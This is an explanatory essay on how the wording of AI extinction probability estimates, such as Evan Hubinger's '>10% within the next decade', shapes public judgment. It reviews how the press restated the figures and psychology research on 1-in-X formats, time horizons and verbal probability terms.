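# How framing of catastrophic AI risk probabilities shapes public and policymaker judgment

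## What is being claimed when someone puts the risk of AI extinction at 10%?

For several years, researchers and executives in artificial intelligence have estimated the chance that the technology will wipe out humanity. Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The public sees these estimates as percentages, as odds ("1 in 10"), in words such as "meaningful risk", and in comparisons with plane crashes or Russian roulette. Research on framing, most of it about health, climate and security, suggests that the form of a risk statement can change how people judge the risk. How far that holds for AI depends partly on what people mean by a figure like 10%. In September 2026, a very large audience encountered such a figure for the first time.

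On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a thread on X he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), agreed that AI could kill everyone and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts, along with replies from other lab employees.

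Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views by the next day (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026) and over 150 million by September 10 (Fortune, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational AI treaty, the radio station Gaydio reported. Hinton spoke at a briefing for US senators on September 16 (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). Pollsters soon asked the public about the risk.

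Some reporters changed the claim when they repeated it. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's probability to Coxon and uses Coxon's deadline of 2030, although Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. The summary under the headline credits Hubinger correctly. A Chinese account of Hinton's BBC interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), also credits the figure to Coxon.

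### A belief with no record to check it against

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he believes something. An insurer's 10% is usually a frequency, meaning, for example, that 100 of 1,000 similar drivers made a claim last year. A bet is one standard way to give a subjective probability a definite meaning. Someone who puts an event at 10% should not care whether a prize depends on that event or on drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. This method fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the prize.

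Forecasters can normally test their probabilities against many outcomes. A meteorologist's 10% forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about a tenth of the days they cover. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because human extinction has never happened and no one would be left to score the forecast if it did. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%. They give survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9999, so if people are still here in 2036, the evidence favors the lower estimate by a ratio of 0.9999 to 0.9, or about 1.11. A reader who started out evenly split between the two would end up at roughly 53 to 47 in favor of the lower estimate.

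Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". They can't be validated, but they can be appraised to some extent. The rules of probability don't allow extinction within ten years to be more likely than extinction within thirty, or extinction to be more likely than a broader category that includes it. Forecasters also build up track records on shorter-term questions. These checks can expose a careless estimate, but they can't show that 10% is right and 5% is wrong.

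Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). There is a separate dispute about whether people should use such numbers at all.

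### The five parts of an extinction estimate

An extinction estimate has five parts: the event, the time horizon, the conditions it assumes, the person speaking, and the basis for the number. Speakers often leave some of these out, and listeners fill the gaps with their own assumptions.

Start with the event. Extinction means that nobody survives. Disempowerment means that people may survive but permanently lose control over their future. A third possibility is mass death that leaves survivors. The choice among these makes a large difference even when the same people do the estimating. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population before 2100 at 12%, according to Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential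 Threat?*

In the spring of 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave two very different estimates. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at 10% to 20%, as Bove reported in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). He put the broader chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. Either number can be cited as "his p(doom)". The newsletter Interconnects credited Hubinger with naming a clear event, "kill all humans", because many people who discuss existential risk mean quite different things by the term. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who spoke up that week, was less specific, and Axios quoted him on extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

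The time horizon matters just as much. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance within ten years would mean about 1% a year, or 27% over thirty years. A 10% to 20% chance within thirty years would mean only 3.5% to 7.2% per decade. So a person who says "10% within ten years" would be more pessimistic about the near future than one who says "20% within thirty". Most people in this debate expect the yearly risk to vary depending on when much more capable systems arrive, which makes an estimate without a deadline even harder to interpret.

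Speakers omit the conditions of an estimate more easily than any other part. Many estimates assume that someone builds superintelligence. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of anyone building it within the period, and a 20% chance that it would cause extinction if built. If they see no other route to extinction by AI, their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Two people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be can still report different totals because they disagree about when it will come. Hubinger made a related distinction between kinds of AI. Gaydio quoted him as calling the risk from present models low; his concern was AI that improves itself.

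An estimate may also be conditional on how people respond to the risk. Scribner printed a chart of expert estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual, with dangerous AI capabilities highest at 21.5%. Such estimates leave out any new laws or changes of course that the warning itself might prompt. The 21.5% also refers to harm well short of extinction, though a hurried reader could easily treat it as comparable to Hinton's 20%.

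Who gives an estimate affects how much weight it deserves, and much of the argument in September was about that. Hubinger works on the problem professionally and sees models before the public does, but his employer was then weeks away from going public. Axios reported that many commentators took his post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing. His colleague Drake Thomas flatly denied that it was marketing.

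An estimate may rest on a calculation, a gut feeling, or deference to other people. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, reached about 20% for a catastrophic outcome in 2023 from several inputs. These included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that the AI itself, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale. Readers can dispute each input separately. Hinton's number mixes judgment and deference. He said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, but that 10% to 20% took account of everyone else's opinions. Both answers are honest, though the first is at least two and a half times the second.

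### Six public figures, six different questions

Hinton's estimate has stayed nearly fixed, but the outcome and time frame attached to it have changed. In 2023 he declined to give a number, saying only that extinction was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). In 2025 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", but cautioned that this was a wild guess (Fortune, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). That July he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". A June 2026 article in Fortune (2026) tied the same range to extinction within 30 years, and another Fortune article tied it to the period after the development of superintelligence.

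According to 凤凰网科技, by September 2026 Hinton was telling the BBC that the window for such a disaster might be ten years or less, down from his earlier estimates of 30 to 50 years and then 10 to 20. If the probability stays at 10% while the window shrinks from thirty years to ten, the risk per year roughly triples, but someone who follows only the percentage would conclude that Hinton had not changed his mind.

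The other well-known estimates are no easier to compare. In most lists, the numbers for Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are near Hinton's. The estimates at the extremes come from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and founder of AMI Labs, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* presents the two together.

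| Speaker | Number | Event | Deadline as reported | Basis or assumption | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | personal judgment | Zeteo |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction, takeover or catastrophic harm, depending on the occasion | 20 years, 30 years or none | gut feeling, adjusted for others' views | Digital Watch, Fortune, The Singju Post |
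| Dario Amodei | 25%, also 10–25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none given | Axios, Scribner |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | "p(doom)", not defined further | none | none given | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99%, also 99.999999% | humanity wiped out | none in Scribner's list | none given | Scribner, TechRadar |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | "p(doom)" | none given | people will build obedient systems (Hinton's account of his view) | TechRadar, The Singju Post |

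Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly," which includes outcomes that people survive, and it has no deadline. The table therefore doesn't show whether he is more worried about extinction than his employee Hubinger. His probability of extinction within ten years could be lower or higher than Hubinger's.

Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand, and no plausible difference in definitions or deadlines accounts for that. Yampolskiy has long argued that people cannot control a system more intelligent than themselves, while LeCun expects designers to stay in charge. Careful definitions would not resolve that disagreement, but they would remove much of the apparent disagreement in the middle of the range.

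### Changes of form and changes of content

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by presenting the same information in a different form. "5%" and "1 in 20" are the same probability, and so are "a 10% chance of extinction" and "a 90% chance of avoiding it" when the event and the deadline are held fixed. If people react differently to two equivalent versions, the form is responsible. But "a 10% chance of extinction" and "a 10% chance of catastrophe" describe different outcomes, so a person who reacts differently to them may be responding to the difference in meaning.

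Coverage of Hubinger's post contains both kinds of change. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) restated ">10%" as odds of better than one in ten, which changes only the form. Chen's headline changed the content: it moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030, attributed the estimate to a different speaker, and dropped the "greater than" sign. Under the constant-risk assumption used above, a 10% chance over Hubinger's decade would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the claimed near-term risk while keeping the 10% figure.

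Putting a number into words falls somewhere between the two. Scribner summed up the week by writing that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, which is equally true of Hubinger's statement and LeCun's. A phrase can be accurate yet leave out most of the information about how large the risk is. Researchers who compare a phrase with a percentage therefore have to establish what number people take the phrase to mean before they can attribute any difference in responses to framing.

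### What a reaction consists of, and what the evidence can cover

Researchers who study reactions to a risk statement can measure perceived likelihood (how probable a person thinks the event is), worry, or policy support (how far the person favors a specific measure, such as regulating or pausing AI development). These can vary separately. Amodei gives a number as high as 25% and runs a company that builds frontier AI. Someone else might think extinction very unlikely and still want strict rules, because the loss would be total. Interconnects treats the probability of complete extinction as too low to be worth discussing, yet calls for a serious debate about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. People can also react with anger, as Newport did in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which treated Hubinger's reply as a threat. An experiment showing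 that "1 in 10" seems larger than "10%" therefore measures perceived likelihood, and researchers would have to measure policy support separately to learn whether the wording changes which laws people favor.

Few experiments have given randomly chosen groups different statements of the same AI extinction risk and measured their reactions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on medical, climate and security risks, and it may not apply to AI. A medical risk is usually based on counted cases and affects one patient, whereas an AI extinction estimate is based on belief, varies by orders of magnitude among experts, and concerns an outcome that would affect everyone. How the risk is stated might matter more for AI, because people have no experience to correct a first impression, or less, if they distrust the number however it is presented.

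The events of September 2026 drew a large audience, but they can't show whether the number itself made the warning spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many earlier ones had not, and the number is only one possible reason. Axios judged that Hubinger's reply made the story far more explosive. But the reply combined a percentage with a blunt phrase about killing all humans, a senior job title and an admission that there was no plan, and Coxon's thread was already spreading widely without any probability in it.

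## Does the same probability seem larger in another numerical format?

Stanciuc restated Hubinger's ">10%" as odds of better than one in ten. The claim stayed the same, but readers may have judged it differently. A writer could also have expressed the figure as "10 in 100", or spread it over the decade as about 1% a year. Psychologists have compared such formats since the early 1990s, in studies involving gambles, diseases, drug side effects and psychiatric patients.

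The best-supported result is that people tend to judge a probability in the 1-in-X format, such as "1 in 20", as modestly larger than the same probability written as "5 in 100" or "5%". Older experiments with jelly beans seem to show the opposite.

### Ten red beans or one

In 1992 Lee Kirkpatrick and Seymour Epstein offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from either a small tray, with 1 red bean in 10, or a large one, with 10 in 100. The odds were identical, but people tended to prefer the large tray. In 1994 Veronika Denes-Raj and Epstein ran a version in which the small bowl still held 1 red bean in 10 but the large one held fewer than 10 in 100, so choosing the large bowl lowered the chance of winning a dollar. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* reports that a majority still preferred an 8-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance. Participants said they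 knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

Ratio bias is the tendency to judge a chance by the size of its numerator. Many people don't show it. In a Japanese survey described in *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, 73.4% of the people who passed a check on whether they had read the instructions chose the better odds, compared with 61.5% of those who failed.

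In *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) asked participants to rate the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death in two sessions a week apart. They read deaths per 100 people in one session and deaths per 10,000 in the other, and gave higher ratings when the numbers were bigger. Bonner and Newell (2008) recount in *How to make a risk seem riskier* that participants rated cancer as riskier at 1,286 deaths in 10,000 people than at 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first.

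*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) points out a weakness in Yamagishi's design. Yamagishi gave the population size only at the start of each session, not with each cause of death. Someone looking at "1,286" on one day and "24.14" a week later has little to go on except the numerator, so the experiment shows how people judge a number when they can't see its denominator. Headlines about AI rarely drop the "in 10" from "1 in 10", but they often leave out the deadline, which similarly leaves readers without information they need to interpret the estimate.

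### Twenty patients in a hundred

In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) described a psychiatric patient to clinicians and asked whether they would discharge him. Of the clinicians who read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would be expected to commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those who read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so.

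Slovic and his co-authors attributed the gap to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. "20 of every 100 patients" makes the reader picture twenty violent people, while "20%" suggests one man who will probably harm nobody. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues reasoned that if imagery explains the gap, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. By that reasoning, Hubinger's blunt wording about killing all humans could have had some of the same effect whatever number came with it.

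Experiments with the general public have found less dramatic effects. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research through 2020 on health probabilities for patients and other lay readers. In five comparisons of percentages with rates such as "10 in 100", people judged the event about equally likely. A sixth found a difference, but its designers had also changed the layout. None of the six measured worry, which frightening images ought to affect most.

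Later experiments did find an effect. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) reports that people saw more risk in "x in 100" than in the equivalent percentage, by 11 points. The gap was 13 points for "x in 1,000" and 30 for "1 in x". In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. For lay readers, the effect of swapping "10%" for "10 in 100" is unsettled and probably small. No data from the public show an effect as large as the doubling that Slovic and his co-authors saw among clinicians.

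Raw counts, which have no denominator, can affect perceived risk differently from percentages. In *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision*, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026) gave people in Japan recent infection statistics in April 2023. Most respondents had been overestimating the risks. The statistics lowered their perceived risk when presented as percentages but not when presented as counts. A campaigner who multiplies a 10% extinction risk by eight billion people and announces 800 million expected deaths is also using a raw count. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is misleading because extinction either kills everyone or does not happen.

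### A numerator of one

Pighin and her colleagues showed each person one risk in one format. In their first experiment, 63 women in the maternity ward of an Italian hospital imagined that they had booked a trip to Kenya. Those who read that the risk of malaria was "1 in 200" rated it as more probable than those who read "5 in 1,000", and they also worried more (5.2 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Both groups considered malaria about equally severe. The researchers then varied the disease, the people and the numbers.

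| Risk | People | Versions compared | Mean rating of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria in Kenya | 63 | 1 in 200 / 5 in 1,000 | 3.8 / 3.1 (of 7) |
| Hepatitis A in Kenya | 80 | 1 in 200 / 5 in 1,000 | 3.9 / 2.9 (of 7) |
| Down syndrome | 100 | 1 in 12 / 10 in 120 | 7.5 / 6.2 (of 11) |
| Down syndrome | 66 | 3 in 48 / 10 in 160 | 3.9 / 3.7 (of 7) |
| Domestic violence in Peru | 87 | 2 in 5 / 40 in 100 | 5.0 / 4.9 (of 7) |

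The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, so the effect appeared only when one of the numerators was one. Alarm at small denominators alone can't explain this pattern, because "2 in 5" did not seem much larger than "40 in 100".

A chance of 10 in 100 seems larger than 1 in 10 in the jelly bean experiments but smaller in the hospital experiments. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *“1-in-X” bias*, suggest that the difference comes from the task. Ratio bias usually appears when people compare two ratios side by side, whereas the 1-in-X effect usually appears when they judge the size of a single ratio. Someone who reads "1 in 10" in a headline is judging a single ratio, so the hospital experiments are the better guide to news about AI.

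The early experiments overstated the effect. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five well-powered replications, three of which produced no statistically significant difference. Combining these with the original experiments (11 comparisons and 1,131 people), they put the average effect at 0.42 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of "1 in 20" would give a higher rating than a random reader of "5 in 100" about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Readers' skill with numbers made no detectable difference to the effect.

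A higher risk rating in one format isn't necessarily less accurate, since people might be underestimating the risk in the other. The 2018 experiments tested this with 975 American online workers by asking most of them to estimate the risk as a number. The scenarios covered four illnesses, with risks from 1.2% to 33%. On average, people overestimated the risk by 3.5 percentage points when they read it as a ratio and by 6.0 points when they read the equivalent 1-in-X, so the 1-in-X format increased the error by about 2.5 points.

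The effect also depended on the response scale. It was 0.63 standard deviations when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but only 0.19 when they answered in numbers. Most people who hear a p(doom) come away with an impression of high or low risk rather than a percentage, so the larger figure may be closer to the effect on them.

Ancker and her colleagues rated the evidence for the 1-in-X effect as strong. The effect appeared in 16 of the 22 findings they judged good enough to use, and it held whether the 1-in-X format was compared with percentages or with rates per 100 or 1,000.

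### Cancelled trips and one-pound bets

In *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, Sirota and Juanchich (2019) tested whether the effect extends to decisions in three experiments with 1,912 British adults. In one, people decided whether to cancel a trip after reading that the malaria risk was "1 in 13" or "10 in 130". In another, they decided whether to take a steroid that could cause depression or hallucinations, with a risk of "1 in 20" or "5 in 100". The National Health Service website used one of these formats for the steroid risk, and the drug's own leaflet used the other.

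Across the three experiments, the 1-in-X version multiplied the odds of the cautious choice by 1.32. If 30% of people would cancel after reading "10 in 130", about 36% would cancel after reading "1 in 13". The researchers traced the shift to people thinking the harm was more likely when they read the 1-in-X version.

These choices were hypothetical. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) used real money in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*. Each of 1,039 online participants received one pound, then chose between losing a few pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. When the certain loss was 5 pence, both options had the same average loss. In the version that described the lottery as tickets in a bowl, 29% chose to gamble when told that "1 in 20" tickets lost, and 46% when told that "5 in 100" did.

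The researchers then made the safe option worse. When it meant a certain loss of 6 pence, 55% of participants gambled if the probability was written as "1 in 20" and 73% if it was written as "5 in 100". At 7 pence, the difference disappeared (74% and 70%). The format seems to affect people who are close to indifferent, but to have little effect on those with a clear reason to choose one way.

### Why would "1 in 20" seem larger?

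The usual explanation for ratio bias is that people focus on the numerator. This can't explain the 1-in-X effect, because someone who ignored denominators would find 5 in 1,000 larger than 1 in 200. Pighin and her colleagues noted this in 2011 and wrote in 2023 that the effect still had no conclusive explanation.

Imagery is the leading candidate explanation. One affected person is easier to picture than five, and may carry more emotional weight. Savadori (2025) found that people judged 1-in-X proportions, but not 3-in-X proportions, easier to visualise than equivalent ratios with larger numbers. People also found it easier to think of real-life examples for 1-in-X proportions.

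Attempts to remove the effect give mixed support to the idea that a vivid single case drives it. In 2011, the effect persisted when people were asked to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar, but disappeared when they saw a picture of the affected and unaffected people. In the 2023 lottery experiments, a grid of winning and losing tickets removed the difference in perceived probability, but a separate group shown the grid still chose differently, with 47% gambling under "1 in 20" and 68% under "5 in 100". If the idea is right, a picture of the whole set can apparently correct people's judgment of the odds without correcting how they bet.

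Sirota and his co-authors also mention the possibility that people associate the 1-in-X format with severe outcomes. In research they cite, family doctors used it for 80.4% of the prenatal risks they communicated. A reader who has mostly seen the format in a clinic might expect bad news when they read "1 in 20".

Which explanation is right matters for AI risk. A medical "1 in 20" refers to one patient among twenty, but a "1 in 20 chance of extinction" doesn't single out anyone, because all of humanity would share the same outcome. If the effect depends on picturing the unlucky person, it could be weaker for extinction, or it could persist because people wrongly picture one person in twenty dying. If it depends on an association with serious risks, it should be just as strong for extinction. No one has run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

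### Natural frequencies need something to count

Advice on risk communication often recommends "natural frequencies", but the recommendation comes from problems in which people have to combine several probabilities. Stating an extinction estimate is a different kind of problem, so "10 in 100" may not be the clearest format for it.

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, that a test detects 90% of cases, and that it also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? With percentages, the reader has to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

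(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts out of 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. So nine of the 98 people who test positive have the disease, or about 9%. The counts already include the rarity of the disease, so the reader only has to add and divide.

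Natural frequencies help people reason about conditional probabilities, but many still get the answer wrong. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) summarises research in which physicians who often made mistakes with conditional probabilities did much better with natural frequencies. Yet Weber, Binder and Krauss, in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), set out to explain why only 24% of people solve such problems even in this format. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* (2023) also reports that people who read natural frequencies as text mostly gave inaccurate percentages, while those who saw icons gave more accurate ones.

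None of this helps with a single probability such as Hubinger's, because the reader has nothing to combine it with. Ancker and her colleagues use the term "natural frequencies" only for sets of linked counts from one pool of patients, which excludes a single "10 in 100".

Another argument for frequencies does apply to single numbers. "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" doesn't specify whom the figure describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013) therefore prefers a sentence such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which names the reference class, the group in which someone could count cases. Extinction has no such group, so "In 10 of 100 worlds like ours, AI kills everyone" makes a belief look like a count, though nobody can list the hundred worlds or say what makes them like ours.

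Imagined futures can still help with arithmetic. For the 10% estimate that multiplies the chance of superintelligence by the chance that it then causes extinction, a speaker could say, "Picture 100 futures. In 50 of them someone builds superintelligence, and in 10 of those 50 everyone dies." This makes the structure easy to follow and shows where a critic might disagree. It is honest as long as the speaker presents the futures as an illustration of a judgment, not as the output of a simulation.

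### A trip, a year, a lifetime

A writer can also make a risk look larger or smaller by changing the period it covers. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in a 1978 study of seat belt use. A single car trip in the United States carried roughly a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a fatal accident, which sounds negligible. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. Of the people who read the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, against 10% of those who read the figures per trip. The researchers recorded only these intentions and did not observe anyone driving.

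Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found an effect in the same direction for floods in 2006. People who read about the risk over a long period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read the figure for one year. A yearly flood risk of 1% is equivalent to about 26% over 30 years if each year is independent, but few people can do that conversion in their heads, so they react to the number they are given.

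Health researchers have barely studied whether stating a risk over a longer or shorter period changes how probable it seems. Ancker and her colleagues found only one usable comparison. In it, people saw much more risk in a lifetime figure than in a ten-year figure, but the lifetime number was higher, which could explain the result. They also found one experiment in which adding a very long interval ("1 case per 3,500 years") reduced perceived threat.

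A short period can instead increase perceived risk when it makes the danger seem close. Reviewing earlier work in 2023, Pighin and her colleagues listed short time frames among the devices that raise perceived risk by creating clear mental images. "Someone dies of this every day" may alarm people more than an annual total.

For extinction, the conversion looks easy. Let *h* be a constant yearly risk. A 10% chance within ten years means that 1 − (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.10, which gives *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. That is 1 in 95. Over 75 years, roughly a lifetime, the chance is 1 − 0.9^7.5, or about 55%. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

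| Chance within ten years | Yearly risk if constant | As 1-in-X | Chance within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 1 in 995 | 7% |
| 5% | 0.51% | 1 in 195 | 32% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 1 in 95 | 55% |
| 20% | 2.21% | 1 in 45 | 81% |

A lobbyist could quote Hubinger's threshold as "1 in 95 a year" and a campaigner could quote it as "more likely than not in your child's lifetime". Both would be arithmetically correct, but if the seat-belt and flood results also apply to AI risk, their audiences would form very different impressions.

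Both, however, would have implied that the risk is constant, which Hubinger didn't claim. Constant risk is a reasonable model for car trips, because each trip resembles the last and the rate can be estimated from accident records. It is a poor model if the danger lies in one transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. In that case the yearly risk is close to zero before the transition, rises sharply during it, and falls afterwards if people survive with the AI systems under control.

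Let *F*(*T*) be the chance that the transition happens within *T* years, and let *d* be the chance that it kills everyone if it happens. The total risk over *T* years is then *F*(*T*) × *d*. If the transition has a 50% chance of happening within ten years and *d* is 20%, the ten-year risk is 10%, as before. If the chance of the transition rises to 95% over 75 years, the 75-year risk is 19%, and the risk can't exceed 20% over any period. A constant risk of 10% per decade would instead reach about 55% over 75 years and continue rising toward 100%.

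The models also imply different future risks for people who survive to 2036. If the risk is constant, they face another 10% risk over the next decade. If the risk comes from a single transition, they face almost none once it has gone well, but most of the danger is still ahead if it has not yet happened.

The one-transition model may also be wrong. Someone who expects a long series of increasingly capable systems, each with its own chance of disaster, sees the risk as closer to a repeated one. A speaker who converts a ten-year estimate into a yearly or lifetime one has to take a position on which view of AI is right. Unlike with seat belts, changing the period usually changes what is being claimed as well as how the risk is expressed, so only the person who gave the estimate can say what the new number should be.

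### Extinction estimates between 1% and 20%

The 1-in-X effect is the most likely to carry over to AI risk. The 2018 experiments covered risks from 1.2% to 33%, which includes nearly all of the range from 1% to 20%, and the money experiments used 5%. "A 1 in 10 chance of extinction" will therefore probably seem slightly larger to readers than "10%". The format added about 2.5 points in the 2018 data, which is small compared with the 10-point width of Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate. Even this small effect is doubtful for estimates as low as LeCun's, because the 2021 COVID-19 experiments gave weak evidence that the difference between formats shrinks as the risk approaches 0.1%.

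Articles that list several experts' estimates raise a different problem, because readers have to compare the figures. With 1-in-X, a larger X means a smaller risk, and equal steps in X are unequal steps in probability. Going from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10 lowers the probability by ten percentage points, while going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 15 lowers it by about three. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong evidence that people compute differences more easily with rates per 100 or 1,000 than with 1-in-X. This should also hold for p(doom) figures, since it depends on the arithmetic rather than on what the numbers describe.

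"A 90% chance that AI doesn't wipe us out" might seem less threatening than "a 10% chance that it does". Ancker and her colleagues found moderate evidence of this effect for illnesses and side effects. In four of eight comparisons, harm seemed more likely when people read the chance that it would happen rather than the chance that it wouldn't. In the other four, the wording made no difference. These health experiments can't show whether the effect holds for extinction, where a 90% chance of survival could itself sound alarming because people normally take humanity's survival for granted.

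The effect on policy support is harder to predict. A traveller deciding whether to cancel a holiday is making a private choice about a risk they accept as real, whereas a voter who reads "1 in 10" in a story about AI may reject the number, have recently heard several other estimates, or already hold firm views on regulation. The lottery results suggest that format would matter mainly for people who are close to undecided.

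## What do people understand by "unlikely", "meaningful risk" and other words?

Replacing "10%" with "1 in 10" moves people's estimates by a few percentage points, but phrases such as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility" can move them by tens of points because readers have to supply the number themselves. Psychologists call such phrases verbal probabilities. Most research on them concerns medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis, and an American intelligence officer gave the best-known account of how they cause misunderstanding.

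### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that, a few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate. They had all worked on the sentence and agreed to it, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

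Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and chose five bands, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with an adjective such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision", and he dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

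### What would an official call a 10% risk?

Governments and scientific bodies later adopted scales much like Kent's. In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires intelligence analysts to choose from seven terms or their listed synonyms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own seven terms for the scientists who write its reports, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

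| Kent | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certainly not, 2–12% | almost no chance, 1–5% | remote chance, up to 5% | exceptionally unlikely, below 1% |
| | very unlikely, 5–20% | highly unlikely, 10–20% | very unlikely, below 10% |
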